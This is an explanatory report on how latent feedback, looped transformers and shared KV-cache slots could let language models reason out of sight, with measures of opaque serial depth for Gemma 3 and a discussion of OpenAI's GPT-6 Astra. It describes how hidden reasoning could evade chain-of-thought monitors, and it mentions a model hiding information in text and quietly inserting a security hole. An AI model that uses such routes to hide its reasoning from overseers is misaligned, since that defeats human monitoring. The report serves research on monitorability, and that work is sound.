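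Xiong and colleagues work out the tradeoff for ALF at 1.6 billion parameters. An ordinary model of that size needs 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, and ALF's training costs 1.253 times as much per token on average:

1.38 ÷ 1.253 = 1.10

If its size is fixed, the ordinary model needs about 10% more compute than ALF to perform as well. If the developer can also make it larger, it does about as well as ALF with the same compute. Feedback is therefore most useful when good text is scarce or when a larger model would be too expensive to run.

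Comparisons with feedback switched on and off show that models learn to use the path from deep states to early layers, and that this path causes much of the improvement. With its feedback off, ALF was no better than an ordinary transformer. But an ordinary transformer can often reach the same average loss by other means, so lacking this path doesn't seem to be a severe handicap for predicting ordinary text.

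Average loss is a poor test of long computations, though, because most tokens are easy to predict. A model could become much better at long chains of dependent steps with little change in its average loss. Fan and colleagues tested feedback on program and grid tasks that require such chains, and it had a very large effect.

### Composing permutations with two layers

Tirosh and colleagues tested models on long chains of permutations of five elements, a task like tracking five cups through a series of shuffles. Each input is a starting arrangement followed by up to 16 permutations, drawn from a fixed set of 12. The model has to identify which of 120 possible arrangements results, so random guessing is right 0.8% of the time. All the models have two layers and about two million parameters.

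Even with eight times the usual training, the ordinary transformer solved only lists of up to six permutations, and its accuracy was at chance on lists of 12. Tirosh and colleagues then trained a LIFT model slowly, one position at a time, passing its real output state along the list. This model solved every length used in training, so two layers are enough for this task when the architecture includes feedback and training runs through the whole chain.

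Two groups of LIFT models were also trained in parallel. One group learned from the states of the sequentially trained LIFT model, and the other from the ordinary transformer that failed at 12 permutations.

| Two-layer model | 12 permutations | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer, eight times the training | 3% | Chance level | Chance level | Chance level |
| LIFT with that transformer as teacher | 100% | About half | Fails | Fails |
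| LIFT with a sequentially trained teacher | Solved | Solved | 96% | 65% |

The two LIFT models have the same wiring. At every position in a list, each can pass its top-layer state back to the bottom layer, so both have a path that grows with the list. Because they received different states during training, one works far beyond its training lengths while the other breaks down at length 16.

The limit may come from how far the ordinary teacher can track the arrangement. At each position, the teacher predicts the arrangement reached so far, and it is correct for about the first six permutations. Two ordinary layers can handle six permutations, so a LIFT model could start from the teacher's last correct arrangement and apply the next six at once. It would then reach 12 without learning to update the arrangement at every step, and it would leave the unlimited path mostly unused.

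The better teacher shows that parallel training can pass on a step-by-step method. But that teacher first had to train sequentially for 40,000 steps, while the student trained for 5,000. No teacher with a proven method for long hidden searches is available for ordinary text, and the larger LIFT models had ordinary transformers as teachers.

### How much of the path a trained model uses

An ordinary transformer can recompute all its hidden states from a finished text in one parallel pass. Feedback prevents this. In a Full-bandwidth Transformer, each position's input includes the top-layer state from the previous position, which isn't in the text, so recomputing the states exactly means repeating the generation one token at a time.

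Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the states with a few parallel passes instead. They tested this on four solutions to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens each. After three passes, the keys in the cache differed from the originals by 1.17%, and the model's top choice for the next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Even when they supplied the recorded hidden states in a single parallel pass, the keys differed by 0.99%, so most of the remaining error probably comes from rounding.

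This also indicates how long a hidden chain the model used. Three passes through 24 layers contain at most 72 layers in sequence, while the feedback path ran through about 420 × 24 ≈ 10,000 layers when the model generated the solutions. If 72 layers can reproduce almost exactly the same states from the text, little of what the model did in these solutions depended on a longer hidden chain. The model must have got whatever else it needed from earlier in the solution through the written steps.

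Four solutions are a small sample, and training never used more than a few passes, so it did little to teach the model to do more. In an artificial test, the feedback path did carry information further. The model was given a long series of changes to eight stored values, and Wang and colleagues used probes to recover one of the values from its hidden states. As the number of changes grew, feedback at only the last token helped less, while feedback throughout the series worked best. The probes show that the hidden states contained the information, but not that the model would use it to answer.

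Reinforcement learning on complete solutions might encourage longer hidden chains, because the model runs its feedback loop for the whole solution and gets a reward for the right answer. Wang and colleagues discuss ways to train a feedback model like this but haven't tested them. They also warn that latent feedback makes a model harder to monitor through its chain of thought, because more computation can happen between the written steps. They suggest monitoring tools that read the hidden states directly.

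## Counting the longest computation between readable tokens: Gemma 3

Many safety researchers hope to oversee language models by reading the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Latent feedback threatens this approach. For ordinary transformers, though, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text, so any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through it at some point.

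The argument leaves open how long a computation has to be. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to count the longest computation between readable tokens and calculate it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Written does not mean readable

Korbak and colleagues claim that a computation with more than L dependent layers has to pass through sampled tokens. This follows from the architecture, whatever the model has learned. Their second claim, that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought," depends on training. They acknowledge that a model could give its tokens completely different meanings that nobody can decode, but they think this unlikely for current models because pretraining on human text teaches a model to use words much as people do.

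Some experiments support this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which researchers tried to get models to evade a monitor while doing tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought, and the models struggled. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite work showing that transformers can in principle hide information in text undetectably, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to evade the monitor.

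A readable chain of thought may also leave out what the monitor is looking for. Suppose a model writes pages of honest reasoning about a difficult program, but the choice to leave a security hole in it takes only a single forward pass and so doesn't need to be written down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud, on tasks a model can't do otherwise, from a propensity to do so, which future training might remove. Counting depth only helps assess necessity. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

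### The longest path through a circuit

Layers are an awkward unit for this count. An attention sublayer does several operations in a row, and it isn't obvious whether a normalization step is a layer of its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations, called gates, and each wire between gates carries one number. They allow two kinds of gate:

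- A gate with two inputs can add them, multiply them, take the larger one, or do any other operation where the grouping of a series of numbers doesn't matter.
- A gate with one input can apply any function that consists of smooth pieces, such as a square root.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. A gate takes at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds (rounded up) of adding pairs.

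Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest:

depth of a network = the minimum, over all circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path in the circuit

The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the network's parameter count. Without this limit, a huge lookup table with the right output for every possible input would count as a fairly shallow circuit, however long the network's own calculation was.

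To define opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join the circuits of all the forward passes into one and mark the points a person can read, which always include the prompt and the final output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that passes through no other readable point. If every token is readable, each such path ends at the next token, so the opaque serial depth of a whole answer is the depth of one forward pass, measured at the end of the text, where attention has the most tokens to add up.

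Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
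3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the results (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, it would be 2 + 12 + 11 = 25. Making the layers 256 times wider less than triples the depth, because the extra work happens in parallel.

Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit with depth proportional to log n can solve every instance of a standard planning problem. In this problem, an agent chooses a series of actions with partly random outcomes, and an ordinary algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the circuit result as a sign that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. Like the other impossibility results, this one concerns the worst case on long inputs.

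### From 4,490 to 11,662 steps

The smallest model in the count, Gemma 3 1B, has one billion parameters, 26 layers and a hidden state of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. The other four attend to the whole text. Each of the 22 local layers takes 169 steps:

| Part of a local layer | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Four normalizations of the hidden state, 17 steps each | 68 |
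| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward sublayer | 28 |
| Adding the two results to the hidden state | 2 |

A normalization rescales the hidden state to a standard size. It needs the sum of 1,152 squares, which takes 11 rounds of addition, and six other operations. A layer that attends to all T tokens takes 151 + 2·log₂ T steps. Looking up the first embedding, a final normalization and computing the vocabulary scores take another 48, so the total is

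22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2·log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8·log₂ T

The model supports texts of up to 32,768 (2¹⁵) tokens. At that length, the count is 4,370 + 8 × 15 = 4,490 steps. The larger models support up to about 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
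| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Every model has between 173 and 188 steps per layer, so the number of layers explains most of the difference in depth.

Text length has little effect on the depth of the computation. A layer with full attention computes two sums with one term per token, first to make the attention weights sum to one and then to combine the values. Each sum takes one more step when the text doubles in length. In Gemma 3 1B, each doubling adds eight steps in total, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 raises the depth from 4,450 to 4,490.

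Each of these steps is much smaller than a step of reasoning. In the search example, one update took six layers of a 48-layer model. Gemma 3 12B also has 48 layers, so a forward pass would have room for only eight such updates, each using about 1,100 of the 8,754 steps. Many of the steps are rounds of addition inside a matrix multiplication.

All the figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a network's function is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes it is an upper bound on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that takes seconds to calculate the depth from a model's code. Its figures are 27 to 29% higher than the hand counts because it misses some shortcuts. For example, it may count adding a constant to a long sum as a separate step, although the constant could be included in the sum.

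Based on this program's results, they suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But it had 28 layers instead of 48, and they measured it on a text of only 512 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the mixture-of-experts design itself. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same program gave the opposite order for two newer Google models, with a depth of 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter version. Since both are upper bounds, the gap may come partly from how the program counts particular operations.

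### What each new path adds

Larger standard transformers are only moderately deeper, but adding a new path between positions can increase depth far more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how depth grows for several architectures. In the table, D is the size of the hidden state, and the last column gives the approximate number of layer-sized steps for a model with 48 layers and 10,000 tokens. For continuous chain of thought, all 10,000 tokens are hidden reasoning steps.

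| Architecture | New path | Depth grows in proportion to | Layer-sized steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | None | L × (log T + log D) | 48 |
| Recurrent network | Sideways, within a layer | (L + T) × log D | 10,048 |
| Continuous chain of thought | Down, from the top layer to the bottom | L × T × (log T + log D) | 480,000 |
| Persistent opaque memory | From one conversation to later ones | No limit in terms of L, T and D | No limit |

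In a recurrent network, a path can go up a layer or right to the next token, but never down. It can take at most 48 steps up and 10,000 steps right, so its maximum length is L + T. With a continuous chain of thought, as in Coconut, the path returns to the bottom after each pass and can climb all 48 layers again, so the maximum is L × T. If a model can store vectors, read them in a later conversation, process them further and store the result, each memory may build on all the earlier ones. The length of the path is then limited only by how many times people use the model.

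The third and fourth rows assume that nobody can read the vectors. If people could read them, each vector would end the path as a token does, and the depth would fall to that of a single pass.

### Who decides what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the person doing the count decide which points are readable, and they suggest two ways to do so. One is to check whether someone who sees only the text or vector at a point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at how the model learned to produce that text or vector. A model that learned by imitating human text will probably use words in their usual sense. Reinforcement learning for correct answers makes this less likely, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it has not yet outweighed pretraining.

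The decision can change the result more than any detail of the circuit. DiffusionGemma, which shares the base architecture of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, starts from a canvas of random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the embeddings of the likely tokens. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways. If the vectors are unreadable, the upper bound is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so even the high figure is normally about a third as large.)

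Engels and colleagues then tested the vectors by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% in each blend. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the kept tokens matched or resembled a token in the finished text no more than ten positions away. The vectors therefore seem to carry mostly guesses about the output.

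One of the exceptions came in a test where DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. Sometimes it first wrote the 3, used it to compute the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The finished text was then missing a digit that the calculation had depended on, although the digit could still be read in the intermediate rounds if they were saved.

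Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. Redwood Research published the first version of their measure in September 2026. They treat an output as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which has three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that humans understand, such as text, code or images.
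- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from this pretraining, apart from a few markers with a plain meaning, such as the end of the text.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded hidden states.

They also rule out any training that sends error signals back through the tokens as if they were continuous vectors.

Coconut, the Full-bandwidth Transformer and blends of token embeddings all fail the second condition, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blends readable if the model's training is unchanged. The two groups' criteria also lead to different verdicts on DiffusionGemma. Redwood Research doubts that reading hidden states can fully replace reading a chain of thought and expects the method to work less well as models grow, so it classes DiffusionGemma as deep despite the tests by Engels and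 colleagues.

Redwood's rule also counts tokens as natural-language-rooted even if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. A low score on their measure therefore means that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand them.

### Two counts for one model

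Redwood's measure, called NLS depth, also uses more powerful gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. For an ordinary transformer in which every layer attends to the whole text, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the size of the hidden state, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives

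26 × (4 × 11 + 15 + 17) = 26 × 76 = 1,976

Redwood Research's detailed count is 1,954. The approximation leaves out the short attention window in most of Gemma's layers, but the error is small. Both figures are less than half of 4,490.

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of 22 layers with a 512-token window | 169 | 73 |
| Each of 4 layers with full attention | 181 | 79 |
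| Everything outside the layers | 48 | 32 |
| Total | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Normalization accounts for much of the difference. Counting a step inside attention, it takes up 82 of the 169 steps in the first count, but Redwood computes most of it in parallel with other work. To normalize a vector, the network divides it by a single number. Multiplying the vector by the next weight matrix first and dividing afterwards gives the same result, so the circuit can work out the divisor while it does the multiplication.

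Redwood also merges operations. One of its gates can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply ReLU, which takes three steps in the other count. Because Gemma's activations have 16 bits, two of them fit into one 32-bit value, which often saves a round of addition.

Both counts are of the same model, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the model can do less, and figures from different methods aren't comparable. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both measured by the same method. OpenAI has similarly compared GPT-6 Astra's depth with GPT-4's.

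By Redwood Research's count, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Redwood expects depth to grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. A Coconut model that took 1,000 hidden steps would multiply its depth by 1,000 at once.

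### When extra depth means little

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a much higher NLS depth than similar models, for a reason that has little to do with reasoning. Twice in each of its 61 layers, it runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a small table of numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps:

100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200

The table has only 16 numbers, and the algorithm has no learned weights, so training can't turn these steps into a hidden search. Redwood Research calls the result a flaw in its definition.

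With 256-bit gates, all 16 numbers would fit into the two inputs of one gate, and each run would count as a single step. But gates that large could also contain whole learned components that have few inputs, so Redwood would have to change other parts of the definition. A larger table would also bring the problem back. A developer could instead explain why a particular calculation shouldn't count.

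Kimi K3, another open model with unusually high depth, is a harder case because it uses DeltaNet layers. These usually run one token at a time, like a recurrent network, but their updates have a special form that lets a parallel calculation give the same result with fairly low depth. The same is true of Mamba, another recurrent design, so the L + T growth in the earlier table applies only to recurrent networks whose updates have no such shortcut. Redwood finds Kimi K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from additional ordinary layers.

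### Possible steps and useful steps

Depth limits what a network could compute with the best possible weights, but a trained network may use very little of that depth. For example, a depth count for the Full-bandwidth Transformer would give the full path of about 10,000 layers, but 72 layers in sequence were almost enough to rebuild its hidden states.

Ordinary transformers also waste depth, for example when they identify a bridge entity only after the layers that could look up the second fact. A copy of that fact in higher layers would allow more hidden reasoning without adding depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that training a model to do several written steps within one forward pass also leaves its depth unchanged. Filler tokens barely change depth either, although they help some models.

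Depth can also fail to reflect communication between models. Redwood Research notes that agents that read parts of each other's KV caches can exchange information that no person can read, while the longest path may grow only slightly.

For these reasons, Redwood proposes that companies also measure how well their models do without a chain of thought, after fine-tuning them on similar tasks. If a new architecture raises those scores much more than overall performance, it has probably made more hidden reasoning possible, whatever its depth. A developer can calculate depth from the design, but can't run these tests until the model exists. The scores also depend on how hard the researchers and the model try to do well.

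## GPT-6 Astra and caches shared between recurrent passes

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model runs some of its layers more than once for each token. Engineers call this recurrent depth, and they call a model that does it a looped transformer. In such a model, a result from a deep layer can go back to an earlier layer at the same position without becoming text, which an ordinary transformer doesn't allow. Whether the result can also reach earlier layers at later positions depends on how the model stores its keys and values.

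### The report and OpenAI's reply

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Others worried more about what might follow Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI didn't.

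Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

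OpenAI has confirmed less than much of the coverage suggests. Pachocki's statement limits the depth but doesn't mention loops, and a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also be consistent with it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on language models, said on 9 September that he thought it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but noted that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't name an architecture. Kahn writes that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That comes close to a confirmation, although The Information's report had already mentioned such a limit.

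Later accounts mostly treat the loops as fact. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* described recurrent depth as a technique introduced with Astra. The article is mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper. The three said they had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning monitorable. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. The dispute is little evidence about Astra's architecture, and in September both Korbak and Balesni had made public statements similar to Pachocki's.

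In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked architecture to hidden reasoning more directly. Its summary lists "some architectural changes" among the factors that improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but doesn't specify which ones. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The finding is slightly at odds with Pachocki's remark in September, though both can be true if architecture is one of several causes.

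OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a similar finding about the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka notes that this doesn't establish that loops are the cause, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and need fewer written steps.

### The same layers several times per token

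The Information compared Astra's design to one that Geiping and colleagues published in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Raschka describes how it processes a token:

1. Two initial layers process the token's embedding.
2. A stack of four layers runs several times. Each run receives the result of the run before, combined with the output of the two initial layers.
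3. Two final layers turn the last result into a prediction for the next token.

A recurrent pass, or loop, is one run through the repeated stack. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation. Whoever runs the trained model can set the number to 8, 32 or 64, or let the model stop once two successive passes predict nearly the same next token. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, the gains mostly ended after about eight passes, while school mathematics and coding benefited from more.

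With r passes, Huginn runs 2 + 4r + 2 layers per token, or 132 layers for 32 passes. The table compares it with two other looped models that Raschka covers. A layer run is one use of one layer, so a layer used twice counts as two runs.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Layers outside it | Passes | Layer runs per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 0 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 0 | 4 | 192 |
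| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Huginn, with more passes | 4 | 4 | 64 | 260 |

Nanbeige uses the weights of its first layer in layer runs 1 and 23. The two runs receive different inputs, so they produce different keys and values, and the software stores them separately. At later positions, run 23 reads only the keys and values stored by run 23 at earlier positions, which the model computed from the output of run 22.

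The L-step bound therefore still holds if L counts layer runs instead of layers. In Nanbeige, a path that doesn't pass through a sampled token can have at most 44 steps, however long the text. Information flows through Nanbeige as it would through an ordinary 44-layer transformer whose upper half has the same weights as its lower half.

A looped model does more computation before each token, but it still samples a token after its last pass. It can also still write out its reasoning, although some of the news coverage gave the impression that loops replace the chain of thought.

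Because the weights repeat, the layers that store the second fact in a two-hop question can look it up on the next pass if the bridge entity appears too late for them on the current one. Looping thus builds in something like back-patching, and training adapts the layers to it. This fits Raschka's summary of *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which found that looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

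### How much a factor of two allows

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains Pachocki's argument with made-up numbers, and OpenAI has never published the real number of layers in GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra runs 180 layers per token, counting repeats, then Astra can do somewhat more computation between tokens than GPT-4, but no more than an ordinary 180-layer model. Nobody objected when companies added ordinary layers to earlier models.

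In the example of the search with 20 updates, doubling the depth from 48 to 96 layers would allow 16 updates per forward pass instead of eight. The model would have to write out its search state once instead of twice. A reader would therefore see less of the search, but the model still couldn't finish it without writing out an intermediate state.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes. It also quotes Greenblatt's worry that OpenAI may be able to keep the number low now and raise it later, perhaps after a little more training. Developers of ordinary transformers can't add depth without adding new layers and training them. Huginn shows that a recurrent model's number of passes can be raised after training, since Geiping and colleagues trained it with an average of 32 passes and then ran it with 64.

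Results from other looped models suggest that more passes don't always help. The Nanbeige team found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Each pass also takes as much computation as the same number of new layers, so looping mainly saves memory for the weights. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study, compared looped and ordinary models at about the same compute per token, the same number of parameters and the same cache size. Raschka reports that running the middle half of the layers twice saved an estimated 6.8 to 18% of training compute. That makes two passes attractive, but it doesn't show whether hundreds would be. Neither result comes from a model as large as Astra.

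Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger, who ran the paraphrasing experiment on Claude, once proposed that a model counts as relying mainly on text if it can't perform more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. He estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model could chain 250 such passes without readable text in between and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks such limits are far too generous. Circuit complexity experts told him that a bound on depth only helps much if it is very low, and he calls a bound in the hundreds fake. He finds staying within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4 may already have been deep enough for some harmful hidden reasoning.

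### When a later pass overwrites an earlier one

All of this assumes that every pass has its own place in the KV cache. With ten passes, the cache for the repeated layers takes ten times as much memory as with one. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to shrink it by giving each position a fixed number of slots, which the passes use in rotation.

If a model makes ten passes per token but has only five slots per position, pass 6 has to reuse slot 1 and overwrites what pass 1 stored there.

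| Slot | First written by | Overwritten by | Passes that read it at the next position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pass 1 | Pass 6 | 1 and 6 |
| 2 | Pass 2 | Pass 7 | 2 and 7 |
| 3 | Pass 3 | Pass 8 | 3 and 8 |
| 4 | Pass 4 | Pass 9 | 4 and 9 |
| 5 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 | 5 and 10 |

When position 1 is finished, its slots contain only entries from passes 6 to 10. Pass 1 at position 2 reads slot 1, so it gets a result from pass 6 at position 1 without that result going through a token.

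Suppose each pass performs one update of a search, and each update needs the previous update's result.

1. At position 1, the ten passes perform updates 1 to 10. Pass 6 starts from the result of update 5 and stores it in slot 1.
2. At position 2, pass 1 reads the result of update 5 from slot 1 and performs update 6. By pass 10, the search has reached update 15. On the way, pass 6 stores the result of update 10 in slot 1.
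3. At position 3, pass 1 reads the result of update 10 and performs update 11. By pass 10, the search has reached update 20.

The search is complete after three positions, and the tokens written in between can be about anything. After n positions, the longest chain has

10 + 5 × (n − 1) updates

or 505 after 100 positions. With a separate slot for every pass, position 100 would stop at update 10, like all the others.

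The opaque serial depth, meaning the longest chain of steps between readable tokens, now grows with the text, as it does in the latent feedback designs, even though no position makes more than ten passes. A limit on passes per token therefore doesn't limit the chain. Geiping and colleagues note that early passes attend to later passes of previous tokens, which makes the computation deeper than the number of passes. Korbak and colleagues' claim that only text can carry information down to earlier layers would not hold for such a model.

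The arithmetic gives an upper bound, because it assumes that attention can carry the whole search state in one slot and that the network has learned to continue from it. Learning this is difficult for the same reason as with latent feedback. In parallel training, every position runs pass 1 before any position runs pass 6, so early passes can never use the results of late passes at earlier positions.

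The same holds for prompts. If the software processes a prompt in parallel, slot 1 still contains the entries from pass 1 when the other positions read it. The chain then grows only during generation, when each position finishes before the next begins.

Sharing slots can also make a model worse. The Nanbeige team tried sharing the cache between their model's two passes. This halved the memory, but the model performed worse than with separate caches, which the released version uses.

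Nothing public shows that Astra shares slots between passes. Pachocki's statement would rule out sharing if he meant the longest path through a whole answer, because a model with shared slots would far exceed twice the depth of GPT-4 even in a short answer. If he meant the depth of computation for a single token, his statement is compatible with sharing. It seems more likely that he meant the longest path, or that Astra has an ordinary cache, which would make the two readings equivalent. He was replying to people who feared long hidden reasoning, and a per-token figure would have been badly misleading if deep results could also pass from earlier tokens to later ones. OpenAI could settle the question by stating which passes can read which cache entries.

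### LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench is a small benchmark meant to measure how many dependent steps a model can carry out without writing anything down. One person made it, and nobody has formally reviewed it.

Each problem gives starting values for four variables and then a long list of random assignments, such as

b = b − d

d = a + 1

c = d − b

The model must give the final value of one variable as a single number. A system prompt tells the model not to reason in text, and the benchmark's author checked that each response used no reasoning tokens. The score is the number of steps at which a model gets half the problems right.

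Astra scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times as high as GPT-4. Anthropic's strongest models could not be tested because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

The first version of the test was flawed because Astra could predict the results of some long but simple problems without going through all the steps. Multiplication and whole-number division make this possible because they produce some results more often than others. For example, when the program divides a small variable by a larger one, the result is 0 whatever happened earlier, so a model that recognizes such patterns can skip much of the calculation.

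The author therefore made two new versions. One uses only swaps between variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. These operations can produce any value, so the most obvious tricks no longer work. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led by about a factor of three.

Another test supports this. Understanding AI cites an independent finding that Astra has 8.6 times the odds of Claude Fable 5.1, the next-best model, of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought. On a task that Fable 5.1 solves half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. So Astra is probably much better at silent reasoning than earlier models, but it isn't yet clear why.

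Doubling the depth of GPT-4 could account for more than a factor of two of Astra's sevenfold lead, because the number of steps may grow faster than depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks that models could do without a chain of thought. At that rate, twice the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The post gives this figure without much confidence and predicts that loops will help less than new layers do. The experiments also measured length by how long a task takes a person, not by the number of steps. The comparison with Sol is even less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published the depth of either model. "Within a factor of two" of GPT-4's depth also includes half its depth, so Astra could in principle be up to four times as deep as Sol.

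Astra may also use its layers more efficiently. A model that needs three layers for each assignment can do twice as many assignments as one that needs six. Looping could help because a layer that has learned to carry out an assignment can do it again on the next pass, while an ordinary transformer has to learn the same skill separately in many layers. Looping would then explain the improvement without any hidden path between positions.

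The revised tasks don't fully rule out parallel methods. Swaps are permutations, which a network can merge in pairs, so 64 swaps need only about six rounds. Mixing XOR with addition makes merging harder because the order of the steps matters, but a network could still merge the steps for small numbers by working out each step's effect on every possible value. The version with a single variable comes closest to testing serial calculation alone.

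Better training should also raise the score somewhat, whatever the model's design. OpenAI's November study found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text better.

Cache sharing is the least likely of these explanations for the benchmark result. The prompt contains all the assignments, and the answer is only a few tokens long. If OpenAI processes prompts in parallel, as is usual, the shared slots could add only a few passes' worth of steps while Astra writes its answer. They could explain a large lead only if the software processed the prompt one token at a time or in small chunks.

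A better test for cache sharing would keep the problems the same and have the model write increasing amounts of irrelevant text before it answers. If each pass has its own cache, the extra text allows more parallel computation but no more sequential computation, so the number of steps the model can complete should level off on tasks that have no parallel shortcut. If the passes share cache slots and the model has been trained to use them, that number could keep rising as the text gets longer.
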